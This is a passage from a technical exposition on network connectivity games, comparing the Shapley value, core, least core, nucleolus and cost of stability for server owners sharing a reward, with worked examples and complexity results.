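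One response is to base payments on servers instead of owners. Yokoo and colleagues assume that each agent has certain skills, which can include resources, and calculate the Shapley value for each skill. The payments then don't depend on how owners divide the skills among real or false names. This works only if the principal knows what counts as a separate skill. If the owner of server a can pass off a1 and a2 as two skills, it still gets 23/30.

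Paying by the server is meant to prevent false names, but it can reward an owner for taking a working backup out of service. Suppose one agent owns both y and z in the network where x needs either of them. The Shapley value is 2/3 for x and 1/6 each for y and z, so the owner of y and z gets 1/3. If the owner conceals z, only x and y are left, both are necessary, and the owner's share rises to 1/2.

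Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, designed a rule to remove the temptation to hide skills as well. The principal calculates the Shapley value of every skill that might exist, then divides the reward among the declared skills in proportion to those values. If only x and y are declared, their values of 2/3 and 1/6 give x 4/5 of the reward and y 1/5. The owner of y and z would now lose by hiding z, because it would get 1/5 instead of 1/3.

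The rule has to give up some of the Shapley axioms in their original form. With z hidden, x and y are equally necessary to the connection that remains, yet x gets four times as much as y. And if d never came forward in Example A, c could contribute nothing but would still get 1/11 of the reward. Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because Ohta and colleagues prove that no rule can at once pay out everything, give null players nothing and never reward an agent for hiding skills. A principal who can check who owns each server may do better to check and keep the ordinary Shapley value.

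### Should an idle backup be paid?

Suppose that in Example A all the messages go through a and b, while c and d are switched on but carry nothing. The Shapley value still gives c and d a combined sixth of the reward. Agent b might well object to sharing the reward with agents that do none of the work.

The model gives little support to b's case, because the value function records whether a coalition can connect s and t, not which route the messages take. If an operator sent all messages through c and d, b would become the idle backup, but its Shapley value would not change.

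Agent b might argue that c and d should get nothing because the network would work without them, but it would also work without b. If agents deserve pay only when the full network would fail without them, the whole reward should go to a. Paying b but not c and d requires another reason, such as b's ability to complete a route with a alone. The Shapley value already accounts for that ability by giving b three times as much as c or d.

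Without the spare route, a and b would each get half the reward. With it, b loses a quarter of the reward, a gains a twelfth, and c and d together get a sixth. So the Shapley value gives c and d a share for making b no longer essential to the connection, even though they carry no messages. They don't get this share for reliability, since the principal's reward is the same with or without a spare route.

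Whether c and d deserve the money therefore depends on what the agents think the reward is for. Agents c and d have earned nothing so far if it is for carrying messages, but a small share seems right if it is for being able to carry them. The Shapley value would then be a sensible way to set that share. Agents a and b still may not agree to pay it, since they can connect s and t by themselves and keep that sixth of the reward.

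## Stable shares: the core and veto agents

A coalition *blocks* a division if it could earn more alone than the division pays its members in total, as agents a and b could in Example A under the Shapley value. Its *excess* is the amount it would gain. If p(C) is the total pay of the members of C, then

e(C) = v(C) − p(C).

Agents a and b receive 10/12 of the reward, so the excess of {a, b} is 1/6. Agents a, c and d receive only 9/12, so their excess is 1/4. The excess of a winning coalition equals the total share of everyone outside it, so agent a frees up more reward to share by dropping b than by dropping c and d, who together receive less. The rescaled Banzhaf index is no more stable, since it gives the same two coalitions excesses of 0.2 and 0.3.

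The *core* is the set of imputations that no coalition blocks, which means that p(C) ≥ v(C) for every coalition C.

### The veto theorem

A simple game has a non-empty core exactly when it has a veto agent, and every division in the core gives the reward only to veto agents. *Power and Stability in Connectivity Games* already relied on this result, which *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (2012) calls a folklore theorem.

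Suppose a division gives a share p_i > 0 to agent i, who is not a veto agent. Then some winning coalition does not contain i. That coalition could earn 1 on its own, but it receives at most 1 − p_i, so it blocks the division. A division in the core therefore gives nothing to anyone but veto agents. If there are no veto agents, nobody can receive the reward, so the core is empty.

Suppose there is at least one veto agent, and the veto agents share the whole reward in any proportions. Every winning coalition contains all of them, so it already receives the whole reward and cannot gain by leaving. A losing coalition would earn nothing alone, so it cannot gain either, and the division is therefore in the core.

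In Example A, agent a is the only veto agent, so the core contains a single division, in which a takes everything. Agent b gets nothing, just as a useless server would. Examples B and C have no veto agent, so their cores are empty and we need a weaker idea of stability for them.

Turning server a into a backbone server, which changes Example A into Example B, makes the network more reliable but removes the only stable division. Bachrach and colleagues note that many real networks have enough redundancy to survive the loss of any one server. A veto agent's server is by definition a single point of failure, so these networks have no veto agents and their cores are empty.

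### Removing one server at a time

The core can contain infinitely many divisions, but a list of the veto agents is enough to describe them all. One can test each agent by removing only its server from the full network and searching from any primary server. The agent is a veto agent if the search misses at least one other primary server.

In Example A, removing a leaves s with no links. Removing b leaves the route through a, c and d, and removing c or d leaves the route through a and b, so a is the only veto agent. A network with fifty agents needs fifty searches, although it has about 10^15 coalitions. Bachrach and colleagues point out that the method works for any monotone simple game in which one can quickly check whether a coalition wins.

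An imputation is in the core exactly when the veto agents' shares add up to 1. This test requires that no agent gets less than it could earn alone, a condition missing from Bachrach and colleagues' version. Without it, the test would accept a division that gives agent a the whole reward and takes 0.1 from d to give to c, even though d would do better alone.

For networks with two primary servers, the result can also be stated in terms of vertex cuts. In *The Least-core and Nucleolus of Path Cooperative Games*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2015) study games in which a coalition wins if it opens a path from a source to a destination. They show that when the players own vertices, the core is non-empty exactly when the minimum vertex cut has size 1. The minimum vertex cut is the smallest set of standard vertices whose removal separates the two ends. In Example A it is {a}, and in Example B it consists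 of b and either c or d. With more primary servers, the core is non-empty if a single standard vertex separates at least one pair of them.

### When fair shares are also stable

The Shapley value is in the core exactly when every agent without a veto is a null player. Every core allocation gives zero to agents without a veto, and an agent's Shapley value is zero only if the agent doesn't complete the connection in any order of arrival.

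In such a game the veto agents can win without the other agents, because removing null players from the grand coalition never changes its value. If a network has both a veto agent and a useful backup, the Shapley value is outside the core. The same is true of any other rule that gives every useful server a positive share, including the rescaled Banzhaf index.

Checking for convexity gives the same answer. In a convex game, the values of any two coalitions add up to at most the value of their union plus the value of their overlap. The Shapley value of such a game is always in the core (see *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*, 2025). In a simple game, convexity means that if two coalitions win, the agents they share also win. Example A is not convex, because {a, b} and {a, c, d} both win but a alone does not.

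Example A therefore contradicts a remark in *Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* that a simple game with a non-empty core is always convex. The paper uses the remark to prove that a simple game with a non-empty core still has one when agents can fail at random. That conclusion is correct, and it has an easier proof. With random failures, a coalition without the veto agent has an expected value of zero, and no coalition has a higher expected value than the grand coalition, so a division that gives the veto agent everything is in the core.

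### Must a veto agent take everything?

It seems extreme that b should get nothing for completing a route with a. The case for this outcome in Example A goes as follows:

1. No coalition can earn anything without a.
2. Agents b, c and d are already in the network and have no costs, so each would accept any payment rather than none.
3. Agent a needs only b or the pair c and d, so the two routes compete.
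4. Agents b, c and d do not join forces against a.
5. Whichever route is left out will therefore offer a better deal, until a has the whole reward.

The table shows how the bidding might go if the reward were 12,000 dollars. The first row gives the Shapley value, and in each later row everyone in the new coalition earns more than in the row before.

| Agreement | a | b | c | d | Who could gain by leaving |
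|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | a, c and d: 3,000 |
| a with c and d | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | a and b: 4,000 |
| a with b | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | a, c and d: 2,000 |
| a with c and d again | 11,000 | 0 | 500 | 500 | a and b: 1,000 |

The first premise is a fact about the network, but the other three are open to question.

**Free entry.** Agents c and d drive down the share b can demand but receive nothing themselves. If running their servers cost them even a dollar, they would do better to switch them off. Agent b would then be a veto agent too, and any split between a and b would be stable. With an even split, a would get 6,000 dollars instead of 12,000, so a would have reason to pay c and d a small retainer to stay. A split that includes a retainer is outside the core, because the core is defined as if c and d were available whether or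 not anyone pays them.

Agent b, however, would prefer that c and d never join. *Assignment games with population monotonic allocation schemes* (2022) cites a 1990 result by Sprumont that if a veto player always gets everything, no player ever loses when others join. In Example A, only this division of the full reward has that property. It requires giving b nothing even when a and b are the only agents and are equally necessary, because b would lose any share it had when c and d arrived and the division moved to the core.

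The bidding also depends on agents looking only one step ahead. If c and d foresaw the later rows of the table, they might turn down the first offer of 2,000 dollars each and keep the 1,000 they already had. The core doesn't account for this possibility because it is defined as if each departure were final.

The bargaining set is one attempt by game theorists to take replies to objections into account. *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set* (Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura, 2019) describes it as checking whether coalitions' objections are credible. If agent a objects to b's pay and threatens to leave with c and d, b needs to answer with a coalition that excludes a and protects b's share, but no coalition can win without a. The bargaining set in Example A therefore also gives a everything.

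The stable sets of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern allow other outcomes. A stable set is a collection of divisions that meets two conditions. No coalition can move from one division in the set to another in the set that all its members prefer, and from any division outside the set, some coalition can move to one inside that all its members prefer. In Example A, the divisions that split the whole reward between a and b form a stable set. This set represents a custom in which a deals only with b, and b may keep any share. If a made a deal with c and d instead, a and b could always find a division in the set that both preferred.

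Such customs can also arise from bargaining. *Dynamic bargaining and stability with veto players* (Anesi and Duggan, 2017) shows that, for patient players and a certain class of voting rules with a veto player, the sets of outcomes that bargaining can settle on are exactly the von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets.

The no-collusion premise is the hardest to defend, because agreements are binding and it is odd to let a and b sign a contract but not b and c. Together, b and c can disconnect s from t, just as a can alone, because each route needs one of them. If they signed a contract to deal with a only as a pair, the pair would be as indispensable as a, and any split between a and the pair would be stable.

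The core depends only on what coalitions can earn, and b and c cannot earn anything by themselves (v({b, c}) = 0), so this threat does not affect it. The Shapley value gives equal weight to what coalitions can earn and what they can prevent others from earning, which helps explain why it leaves b, c and d with 5,000 of the 12,000 dollars.

If a contract between b and c were not fully binding, a could still gain by paying one of them to break it. For example, if a received 6,000 dollars and b and c received 3,000 each, a could offer b 4,000 to break the contract, leaving 8,000 for a.

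Models of repeated bargaining differ on how long others can resist a veto player. Nunnari, in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power*, analyses a committee that repeatedly divides a dollar, with each agreement staying in force until the members replace it. The veto player eventually gets almost everything, whatever the starting division. This takes longer if the members are patient or the veto player has less control over the agenda. Sethi and Verriest, in *Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining*, find that cooperation among the other players can hold the veto player back. The veto player can sometimes benefit by giving the others more influence over proposals, because this can break up their cooperation. They report that their results fit existing experimental data better than earlier models do.

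Neither model is a connectivity game, but both are relevant if the principal pays every month and each month's division is the starting point for the next month's. In that case, agent a would most plausibly get the whole reward if the backups cost almost nothing to run and their owners cannot coordinate.

### Tree networks

Fairness and stability do not conflict in a tree. Suppose there are three primary servers, 1, 2 and 3, and four agents, h, j, k and u. Agent h is linked to 1, j, k and u. Agent j is also linked to 2, and k to 3.

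The essential servers, those on a path between two primary servers, are h, j and k, while u is a dead end. Bachrach and colleagues show that a coalition wins exactly when it contains all the essential servers. It needs all of them because a tree has only one path between any two servers, and they are enough because every other server on those paths is a primary or backbone server. Every essential agent is therefore a veto agent, and every other agent is a null player.

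If there are m essential servers, the solutions are as follows.

| Solution | Any tree | This tree (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/m for each essential agent | 1/3 each for h, j and k |
| Banzhaf index | 2^(1−m) for each essential agent | 1/4 each for h, j and k |
| Core | any split among the essential agents | any split among h, j and k |
| Nucleolus | 1/m for each essential agent | 1/3 each for h, j and k |
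| ε-core | essential agents get at least 1 − ε in total | h, j and k get at least 1 − ε in total |

All the other agents get zero under the first four solutions. The Shapley value of each essential agent is 1/m because the last essential agent to arrive completes the connection, and each is equally likely to be last. Its Banzhaf index is (1/2)^(m−1) because it is critical only when the other m − 1 essential agents are all present, and each of them is present in half of the coalitions. With eleven servers, all essential, each has an index of only about 0.001.

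In a tree, if the grand coalition wins and the empty coalition loses, at least one agent must be essential, so the core is never empty. But the core does not determine how the essential agents should share the reward. For example, agent j could take everything, and h and k still could not do better by leaving.

The nucleolus is the one imputation that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. Iñarra and colleagues list two properties that determine it here. It is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, and it does not depend on the players' names. The first property means that u gets nothing, and the second means that h, j and k get equal shares, because they are interchangeable. Fang and colleagues state the same rule for every simple game with veto agents, so in Example A the nucleolus gives a everything.

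The ε-core allows excesses of up to ε. In a tree, the coalition with the most to gain is the set of essential agents, and its excess is whatever the other agents receive. If u gets 5% of the reward, h, j and k can gain 5% by leaving without u, so the division is in the ε-core if ε is at least 0.05. Bachrach and colleagues state in their theorem that the essential agents must get *more* than 1 − ε, but their definition requires only "at least". With ε = 0, the strict version would exclude every division in the core.

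In a tree, neither index helps an administrator much in deciding which server to protect, because all the essential servers tie. If h fails, no two of the three primary servers can reach each other, but if j fails, only server 2 is cut off. Both indices still give h and j the same score because a coalition that connects only some of the primary servers earns nothing.

### Are real networks trees?

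Bachrach and colleagues suggest that trees are common in practice. They write that when lines are expensive, builders use trees for many networks, including parts of the internet's backbone. They also argue that networks of internet suppliers and customers are likely to be trees. In the 2008 version of the argument, if company A bought its connection from B, B from C, and C from A, the three would form a cycle and A would be paying for its own connection.

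This argument rules out only cycles in which every company buys from the next. Example A could be a network of suppliers and customers in which s buys from a, a buys from b and c, c buys from d, and b and d both buy from t. No company is its own customer, but a, b, t, d and c form a cycle, so the network is not a tree.

Buying from two suppliers, as agent a does, is called multihoming, and companies do it to stay online if one supplier fails. Networks also exchange traffic through peering, in which two networks connect directly and neither is the other's customer, so the argument about purchases does not apply to these links. Bachrach and colleagues give no data on how many networks are trees, but their remark about redundancy in real networks suggests that many are not.

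Similarly, they see no advantage in having several paths between two firms in an electricity grid, but this is true only while every line works.

The results can also hold for networks that are not trees. Adding a link between j and k creates a cycle, but h, j and k are still all necessary and together sufficient, so the table does not change. The results depend on whether the veto agents can win by themselves. After removing each server in turn to find the veto agents, one can check this with one more search that uses only their servers and the primary and backbone servers.

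## When no division is stable: the least core, the nucleolus and subsidies

Example B has an empty core because b can win without c and d, and they can win without b. Each side would have a reason to leave unless it got the whole reward.

Even when no division is stable, some are less unstable than others. If b gets a share p_b, b could gain 1 − p_b by leaving, and c and d, who get the rest, could gain p_b by leaving together. The two gains always add up to 1, so the larger one is at least 1/2. Under the Shapley value, b could gain 1/3 and the pair could gain 2/3. An even split between b and the pair makes both gains 1/2.

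### The ε-core and the least core

The ε-core allows excesses of up to ε. Bachrach and colleagues justify it by pointing out that splitting off may be costly, so a group with little to gain might not leave. If leaving would cost any group 5% of the reward in legal fees, no group would gain by leaving under any division in the 0.05-core.

In Example B, the smallest ε that allows any division is 1/2, so the least core contains every division that gives b half the reward and splits the other half between c and d in any proportion. These are the least unstable divisions, but they are stable only if leaving costs at least half the reward.

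We cannot get a useful least core by choosing from the imputations alone. In Example B, b can win by itself, so the only imputation gives b the whole reward and leaves c and d with an excess of 1. We therefore let b, like any other coalition, receive less than it could earn alone. From here on, a division only has to pay out the whole reward without giving anyone a negative share. The formal definition used by Fang and colleagues still requires each player to receive at least what it could earn alone, but the linear program they solve drops this condition.

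A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. For the least core of a simple game, it is:

minimise ε, subject to p(C) ≥ 1 − ε for every winning coalition C, Σ p_i = 1, and p_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

Losing coalitions need no constraint because their excess is never positive. Among winning coalitions, only the minimal ones need constraints, since extra members never lower a coalition's total payoff. Example B has two minimal winning coalitions, which give p_b ≥ 1 − ε and p_c + p_d ≥ 1 − ε. Adding these gives 1 ≥ 2 − 2ε, so ε is at least 1/2.

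The ε-core assumes that leaving costs a coalition the same amount however many members it has. *Subsidies, Stability, and Restricted Cooperation in Coalitional Games*, by Meir, Rosenschein and Malizia, also considers a *weak* ε-core, in which the cost is ε for each member. In Example B, c and d together would then face twice b's cost. The smallest ε that makes a division stable is 1/3, which gives b 2/3 of the reward and leaves 1/3 for c and d. The least unstable division therefore depends on what makes leaving costly. It is the even split if the cost is fixed, such as that of drafting one new contract, but b gets more if each server must be reconfigured.

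### Paying the agents to stay together

Someone who wants all the agents to stay together could also add money. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest outside payment that makes a stable division possible. The agents receive it only if they all stay together.

Let T be the smallest total payment that gives every winning coalition at least 1:

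T = min Σ p_i, subject to p(C) ≥ 1 for every winning coalition C, and p_i ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The agents already have a reward of 1 to share, so they need a subsidy of T − 1. In Example B, b needs 1, and c and d together need 1, so T is 2 and the subsidy is 1.

T also determines the least-core value, which is ε = 1 − 1/T. Take payments that add up to T and give every winning coalition at least 1, and divide them all by T. They now add up to 1 and give every winning coalition at least 1/T, so no excess is above 1 − 1/T. Conversely, suppose some division keeps every excess at or below an ε smaller than 1. Every winning coalition then gets at least 1 − ε, so dividing all the shares by 1 − ε gives every winning coalition at least 1 and raises the total to 1/(1 − ε). That total cannot be less than T, so ε cannot be less than 1 − 1/T.

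The least core is thus the set of cheapest stable payments, scaled down to add up to the reward. It also follows that the subsidy equals ε/(1 − ε), so in a simple game either number can be calculated from the other. In other games they are more loosely related. Meir and colleagues prove that when a game with n agents has an empty core, the subsidy is at least n/(n − 1) times the least-core value, and the 2009 paper shows that it is at most n times that value.

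A subsidy may let the agents reach stability without giving up a fair division. In Example B they could start from the Shapley value, 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and give each agent another third of a reward. The totals are then 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which no coalition can improve on, and the extra payments add up to the smallest subsidy. Meir and colleagues use the term *extended core* for the divisions that the smallest subsidy can make stable in this way. In Example B it contains every division of the reward.

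It is less clear who would pay the subsidy. The principal seems the natural candidate, but it also offers the reward that tempts agents to leave. It could spend less by announcing that it will reward only the full group, since every agent would then be a veto agent and every division would be stable. A subsidy makes more sense if the principal cannot keep to that rule, or if a third party, such as a regulator, wants the whole network to stay together.

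### Two primary servers: counting separate routes

With two primary servers, T is the size k of the minimum vertex cut. Paying 1 to each agent in a minimum cut is enough, because every route from s to t passes through the cut and so every winning coalition contains an agent who gets 1. T is therefore at most k. Menger's theorem implies that the network also has k routes from s to t with no agent in common. The agents on each route must receive at least 1 in total, so T is at least k.

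The least-core value is therefore 1 − 1/k. In *Path coalitional games*, Aziz and Sørensen (2011) derived this formula from a contest in which an attacker tries to intercept a message. Fang and colleagues then showed that the least core consists of every division that pays 1/k to each agent in one minimum cut, together with all weighted averages of these divisions.

The minimum cuts in Example B are {b, c} and {b, d}. They give the divisions (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), and their weighted averages give every way for c and d to share their half. The theorem assumes there are no backbone servers, but we can remove server a by linking its neighbours s, b and c directly to one another, which does not change who wins. The paper's version for server owners should divide by k. It instead divides by the maximum flow of the original network, which can count routes that share a server, so the shares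 might add up to less than 1.

An agent who is in no minimum cut gets nothing in any least-core division. Suppose s reaches a backbone hub through any one of three servers, and the hub reaches t through either of two others. The only minimum cut is the pair next to t, so those two agents get half the reward each. The three agents next to s get nothing, although no message could reach the hub without at least one of them. Agents with many substitutes can therefore get nothing in the least core, as b did in the core in Example A.

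Each additional separate route makes the network harder to break, but it also raises the subsidy needed to keep the owners together by one full reward. A network with five separate routes needs a subsidy of four rewards, and without it some coalition can always gain at least 80% of the reward by leaving.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that every winning coalition can collect a reward. With two primary servers, an empty core means that k is at least 2, so the game is improper. If the principal in Example B will pay only once, no subsidy is needed when it prefers b or when nobody knows its preference, because b is then a veto agent. If it prefers c and d, the game matches Example C, and the subsidy is half a reward. The full extra reward is therefore an upper estimate for a principal that wants only one connection.

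Owners can also exploit the cut rule. If b's owner installs a second server alongside the first and registers it under another name, k rises from 2 to 3. Each route then gets a third of the reward, so the owner's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding a server in series would not help this owner, because the route's share would stay the same.

### Choosing one division: the nucleolus

In Example B, the least core allows any split of their half between c and d, even one that gives all of it to one of them. The nucleolus is the single division found by then minimising the next largest excess, and so on.

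| Coalition | Excess at the Shapley value (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) | Excess at (1/2, 1/2, 0) | Excess at the nucleolus (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c and d | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b and c | 1/6 | 0 | 1/4 |
| b and d | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c | −1/6 | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| d | −1/6 | 0 | −1/4 |

The second and third divisions are both in the least core, since their largest excess is 1/2. But when c takes the whole half, b and d can also gain 1/2 by leaving together. Giving c and d a quarter each lowers that gain to 1/4. Under any other split of that half, one of them would get less than a quarter, and b could gain more than 1/4 by leaving with that player. The nucleolus is therefore (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

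(If we allowed only imputations, the nucleolus would give b everything. Game theorists call the version without that restriction the *prenucleolus*.)

For larger networks, one can find the nucleolus by solving a sequence of linear programs. The first finds the least core. Each later program keeps fixed any coalition's pay that can no longer change, and minimises the largest excess among the other coalitions. This needs at most n rounds, but each program can have an enormous number of constraints. Fang and colleagues show that with two primary servers, only single agents and routes matter as coalitions, and that the calculation takes polynomial time.

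The nucleolus and the Shapley value divide the reward very differently when one route is long. Suppose the alternative to b is a chain of ten servers instead of two. The Shapley value gives b 10/11 of the reward, because b completes the connection unless all ten others arrive first. The nucleolus still gives b a half and the ten others a twentieth each. It reflects the chain's threat to leave as a group, but not how hard it might be to get ten owners to agree.

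### Three or more primary servers

The cut rule fails in Example C. Separating any two of its primary servers requires removing two agents; for servers 1 and 2, these are e and either f or g. If the rule held, T would be 2, the least-core value would be 1/2 and the subsidy would be a full reward.

The correct numbers are smaller. Each pair of agents wins, so each pair must get at least 1. Adding the three constraints counts every agent twice, so the total must be at least 3/2, and paying each agent 1/2 reaches that total. T is therefore 3/2, the least-core value is 1/3, and the subsidy is half the reward. The only division in the least core gives each agent 1/3, so it is also the nucleolus.

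Half of the argument for the cut rule still works. Paying 1 to each agent in a cut between any two primary servers gives every winning coalition at least 1, so T is never larger than the smallest such cut. But the other half requires k separate winning coalitions, and the agents on a route between two primary servers no longer always form one. In Example C, e provides one route from server 1 to server 2, and f and g provide another, but e alone is not a winning coalition because it does not reach server 3.

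The gap between T and the smallest cut can be wider than this. *Bounds on the Cost of Stabilizing a Cooperative Game* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2018) shows that if any q of n agents win and no smaller group does, T is n/q. A ring with eleven primary servers and one agent between each pair of neighbours survives the loss of any one agent but not of two. Any ten agents therefore win, so T is 11/10, while the smallest cut contains two agents.

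| Network | Smallest cut | T | Least-core value ε | Subsidy | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | all to a |
| Example B | 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
| Example C | 2 | 3/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 each |
| Ring of eleven primaries | 2 | 11/10 | 1/11 | 1/10 | 1/11 each |

Like Example B, the large ring has no veto agent and an empty core, but a subsidy of a tenth of the reward is enough to stabilise it. An empty core is therefore a poor measure of how unstable a network is.

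Linear programming gives a general way to prove that T cannot be smaller. Each winning coalition gets a weight, chosen so that the weights of the coalitions containing any one agent add up to at most 1. The sum of all the weights is a lower bound on T, and the largest such sum equals T. In Example B, {b} and {c, d} get a weight of 1 each, for a total of 2. In Example C, each pair gets a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3/2. With two primary servers, whole-number weights on separate routes can always reach this maximum, so T is a whole number.

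### Why testing a division is hard

Checking whether a proposed division is in the ε-core for a given ε is easy with two primary servers. The coalition with the largest excess is the winning coalition with the smallest total share, and a standard shortest-path method finds it by treating each owner's share as the length of their server. When the number of primary servers is not restricted, Bachrach and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete, even if every agent gets the same share and there is only one backbone server.

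The proof that the problem is as hard as any in coNP converts instances of the vertex cover problem into networks. Each instance consists of a graph with n vertices and at least two edges, and a number t.

1. For each vertex of the graph, create a standard server with its own agent.
2. For each edge of the graph, create a primary server and link it to the two standard servers at the ends of that edge.
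3. Create one backbone server and link it to every standard server.
4. Give each agent 1/n of the reward, and set ε = 1 − t/n.

The winning coalitions are exactly the vertex covers. Each primary server has only two neighbours, so a coalition that owns neither leaves it cut off. A winning coalition must therefore include at least one end of every edge, which makes it a vertex cover. Conversely, if a coalition is a vertex cover, every primary server can reach the backbone server through one of the coalition's servers, so all the primary servers can reach one another.

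Under the equal division, a vertex cover with m vertices gets m/n of the reward, so its excess is 1 − m/n. This is greater than ε exactly when m < t. The equal division therefore passes the test exactly when every vertex cover has at least t vertices.

The last sentence of the 2013 proof reverses this, giving the answer as yes exactly when the graph has a cover of size at most t. A triangle is a counterexample. The construction turns it into Example C with an added backbone server that doesn't affect who wins. If t is 3, then ε is 0. The triangle's smallest cover has two vertices, so the reversed statement would put the equal division in the core, but the core is empty.

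The theorem still holds after the correction. If ε = 1 − (t + 1)/n, the equal division is outside the ε-core exactly when the graph has a vertex cover with at most t vertices. A fast test for membership in the ε-core would therefore give a fast method for vertex cover.

The same construction shows that the least-core value itself is hard to compute. The vertices outside a vertex cover form an independent set, meaning that no edge joins any two of them. Rewriting the linear program in terms of these sets gives ε = 1/χ_f, where χ_f is the graph's fractional chromatic number. χ_f is a relaxed version of the number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. For a triangle, χ_f = 3, which gives the least-core value of 1/3 in Example C. Computing χ_f is NP-hard in general.

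The construction also extends to primary servers linked to more than two agents, each of which is cut off only if all its agents are absent. With enough such servers, a network can reproduce any monotone simple game in which the grand coalition wins and the empty coalition loses, so connectivity games can be as unstable as any simple game.

The 2018 paper shows that if no two winning coalitions are disjoint, T is at most the square root of n, and that some games come close to this limit. One has seven agents and seven teams of three, where any two teams share exactly one member and each agent is on three teams. A coalition wins if it contains a whole team. The cheapest stable payment gives each agent 1/3, so T is 7/3 and the subsidy is 4/3 of the reward. The objection about paying twice does not apply here, because no two coalitions could win at the same time.

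### Steiner trees and approximate answers

Finding the winning coalition with the lowest total pay is a version of the Steiner tree problem. In the usual version, each link has a cost, and the task is to find the cheapest set of links that connects certain points, called terminals. In a connectivity game, the vertices have costs instead of the links. The primary servers are the terminals, each agent's server costs what that agent is paid, and the primary and backbone servers are free. Bachrach and colleagues mention the resemblance in a footnote.

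The connection is useful because exact methods exist for Steiner trees with few terminals. Their running time grows exponentially with the number of terminals but only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network. Aziz and Sørensen prove that a division in the least core can be computed quickly if there is a fast way to find the winning coalition that receives the least under a proposed division. The linear program has a huge number of constraints, but the solver only needs to find one that its current solution violates. A network with three primary servers and hundreds of agents is therefore manageable, and the difficulty comes from having many primary servers.

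With many primary servers, an approximate answer can be used instead. Suppose a method always finds a winning coalition whose pay is at most twice that of the lowest-paid one, and for a given division it finds a coalition that gets 60% of the reward. The lowest-paid winning coalition then gets between 30% and 60%, so the largest excess is between 0.4 and 0.7. The division fails the test for any ε below 0.4 and passes for any ε of 0.7 or more, but the result is inconclusive for values in between.

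The same method could set a subsidy, giving payments that stop every coalition from leaving and add up to at most about twice T. For Steiner trees with costs on the vertices, however, the guaranteed factor grows with the logarithm of the number of terminals, and no fast method can do much better unless P equals NP.

Another approach is to replace the game with an easier one. *Approximate Stability of Subadditive Games and Traveling Salesman Games* (2025) does this for players who share the cost of a tour that visits them all. Even finding the shortest tour is hard, but comparing the game with a simpler cost-sharing game shows that the subsidy never has to exceed half the cost of the full tour. The simplest replacement for a connectivity game ignores all but two of the primary servers. Payments that are stable for those two are stable for the whole network, because every coalition that connects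 all the primary servers also connects those two. This gives the cut bound again, which is quick to compute but in Example C gives a subsidy twice as large as necessary.

### A reward for every separate route

Instead of subsidising the full group, the principal could pay a full reward to each coalition that connects the primary servers. The agents could then split into several separate coalitions. An outcome specifies these coalitions and a payment to each agent, with each coalition sharing exactly what it earns among its members. The outcome is stable if no set of agents, whether from one coalition or several, could earn more together than it already gets. The *coalition-structure core* is the set of stable outcomes.

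One such outcome is the arrangement described earlier for Example B, in which b works alone and c and d share a second reward. Fang and colleagues prove that with two primary servers a stable outcome always exists. The stable payments are the weighted averages of the minimum cuts, as in the least core, but without dividing by k. The principal therefore spends the same amount whether it pays one reward and a subsidy of k − 1 to keep all the agents in one group, or k rewards to k separate groups.

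With three primary servers, separate rewards may not help. No two winning coalitions in Example C are disjoint, so the agents can earn only one reward at a time, but stability requires payments totalling 3/2. The coalition-structure core is therefore empty. In general, it is non-empty exactly when T equals the largest possible number of disjoint winning coalitions. *Coalition Games on Interaction Graphs* (2015) studies the ratio of T to that number, which measures how many times their earnings the agents need to stay together. The ratio is 1 in Example B and 3/2 in Example C.

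### When the shared links are the bottleneck

A backbone server in a connectivity game can carry any number of routes at once. Real shared equipment has limited capacity, which matters if the principal pays for each route. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) analyse this case in *Flow Games with Public Arcs*. Their players own one-way links, called arcs, instead of servers. Public arcs, the counterpart of backbone servers, belong to nobody and are free for every coalition to use. Each arc can carry one route, and a coalition's value is the number of routes it can run at once from a source to a destination.

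Example B takes this form if we replace each server with an entrance and an exit joined by an arc. Agents b, c and d own their arcs, and the arc for a is public. Agent b can still earn 1 alone, and c and d can still earn 1 together, but all three together can earn only 1 because both routes pass through a, so the core is empty. If a could carry both routes, the three together would earn 2, and paying 1 to b and a total of 1 to c and d would be stable.

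For networks that can carry only one route in total, Lu and colleagues let k be the size of the smallest cut that contains no public arcs. They then replace each public arc with k parallel copies, which removes the bottleneck and gives the enlarged game a non-empty core. Dividing the payments in that core by k gives the least core of the original game, and the nucleolus scales in the same way. They define excess with the opposite sign, so their least-core value of 1/k − 1 corresponds to ε = 1 − 1/k. For Example B, k is 2 and ε is 1/2, as before.

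Networks that can carry two or more routes need a different method. Lu and colleagues describe the least core of these networks using a number of constraints proportional to the number of arcs, and they compute the nucleolus in polynomial time. An earlier algorithm by Potters, Reijnierse and Biswas worked only when the core was non-empty. In each round, Lu and colleagues' algorithm must find the coalition with the largest excess among those whose pay is not yet fixed. They reduce this to finding a minimum-cost flow that avoids certain combinations of arcs, and they show how to do so quickly.

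The result depends on every arc having the same capacity. If capacities differ, computing the nucleolus is NP-hard in general, and the paper leaves open which networks of that kind might be easier. The result also covers only one source and one destination. Extending the method to three or more primary servers would require a similar search over Steiner trees instead of flows, which the paper does not provide.

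## Finding the critical points of failure

An administrator deciding which servers to protect cares about failures rather than payments, but can use the same solution concepts, each to answer a different question about failure.

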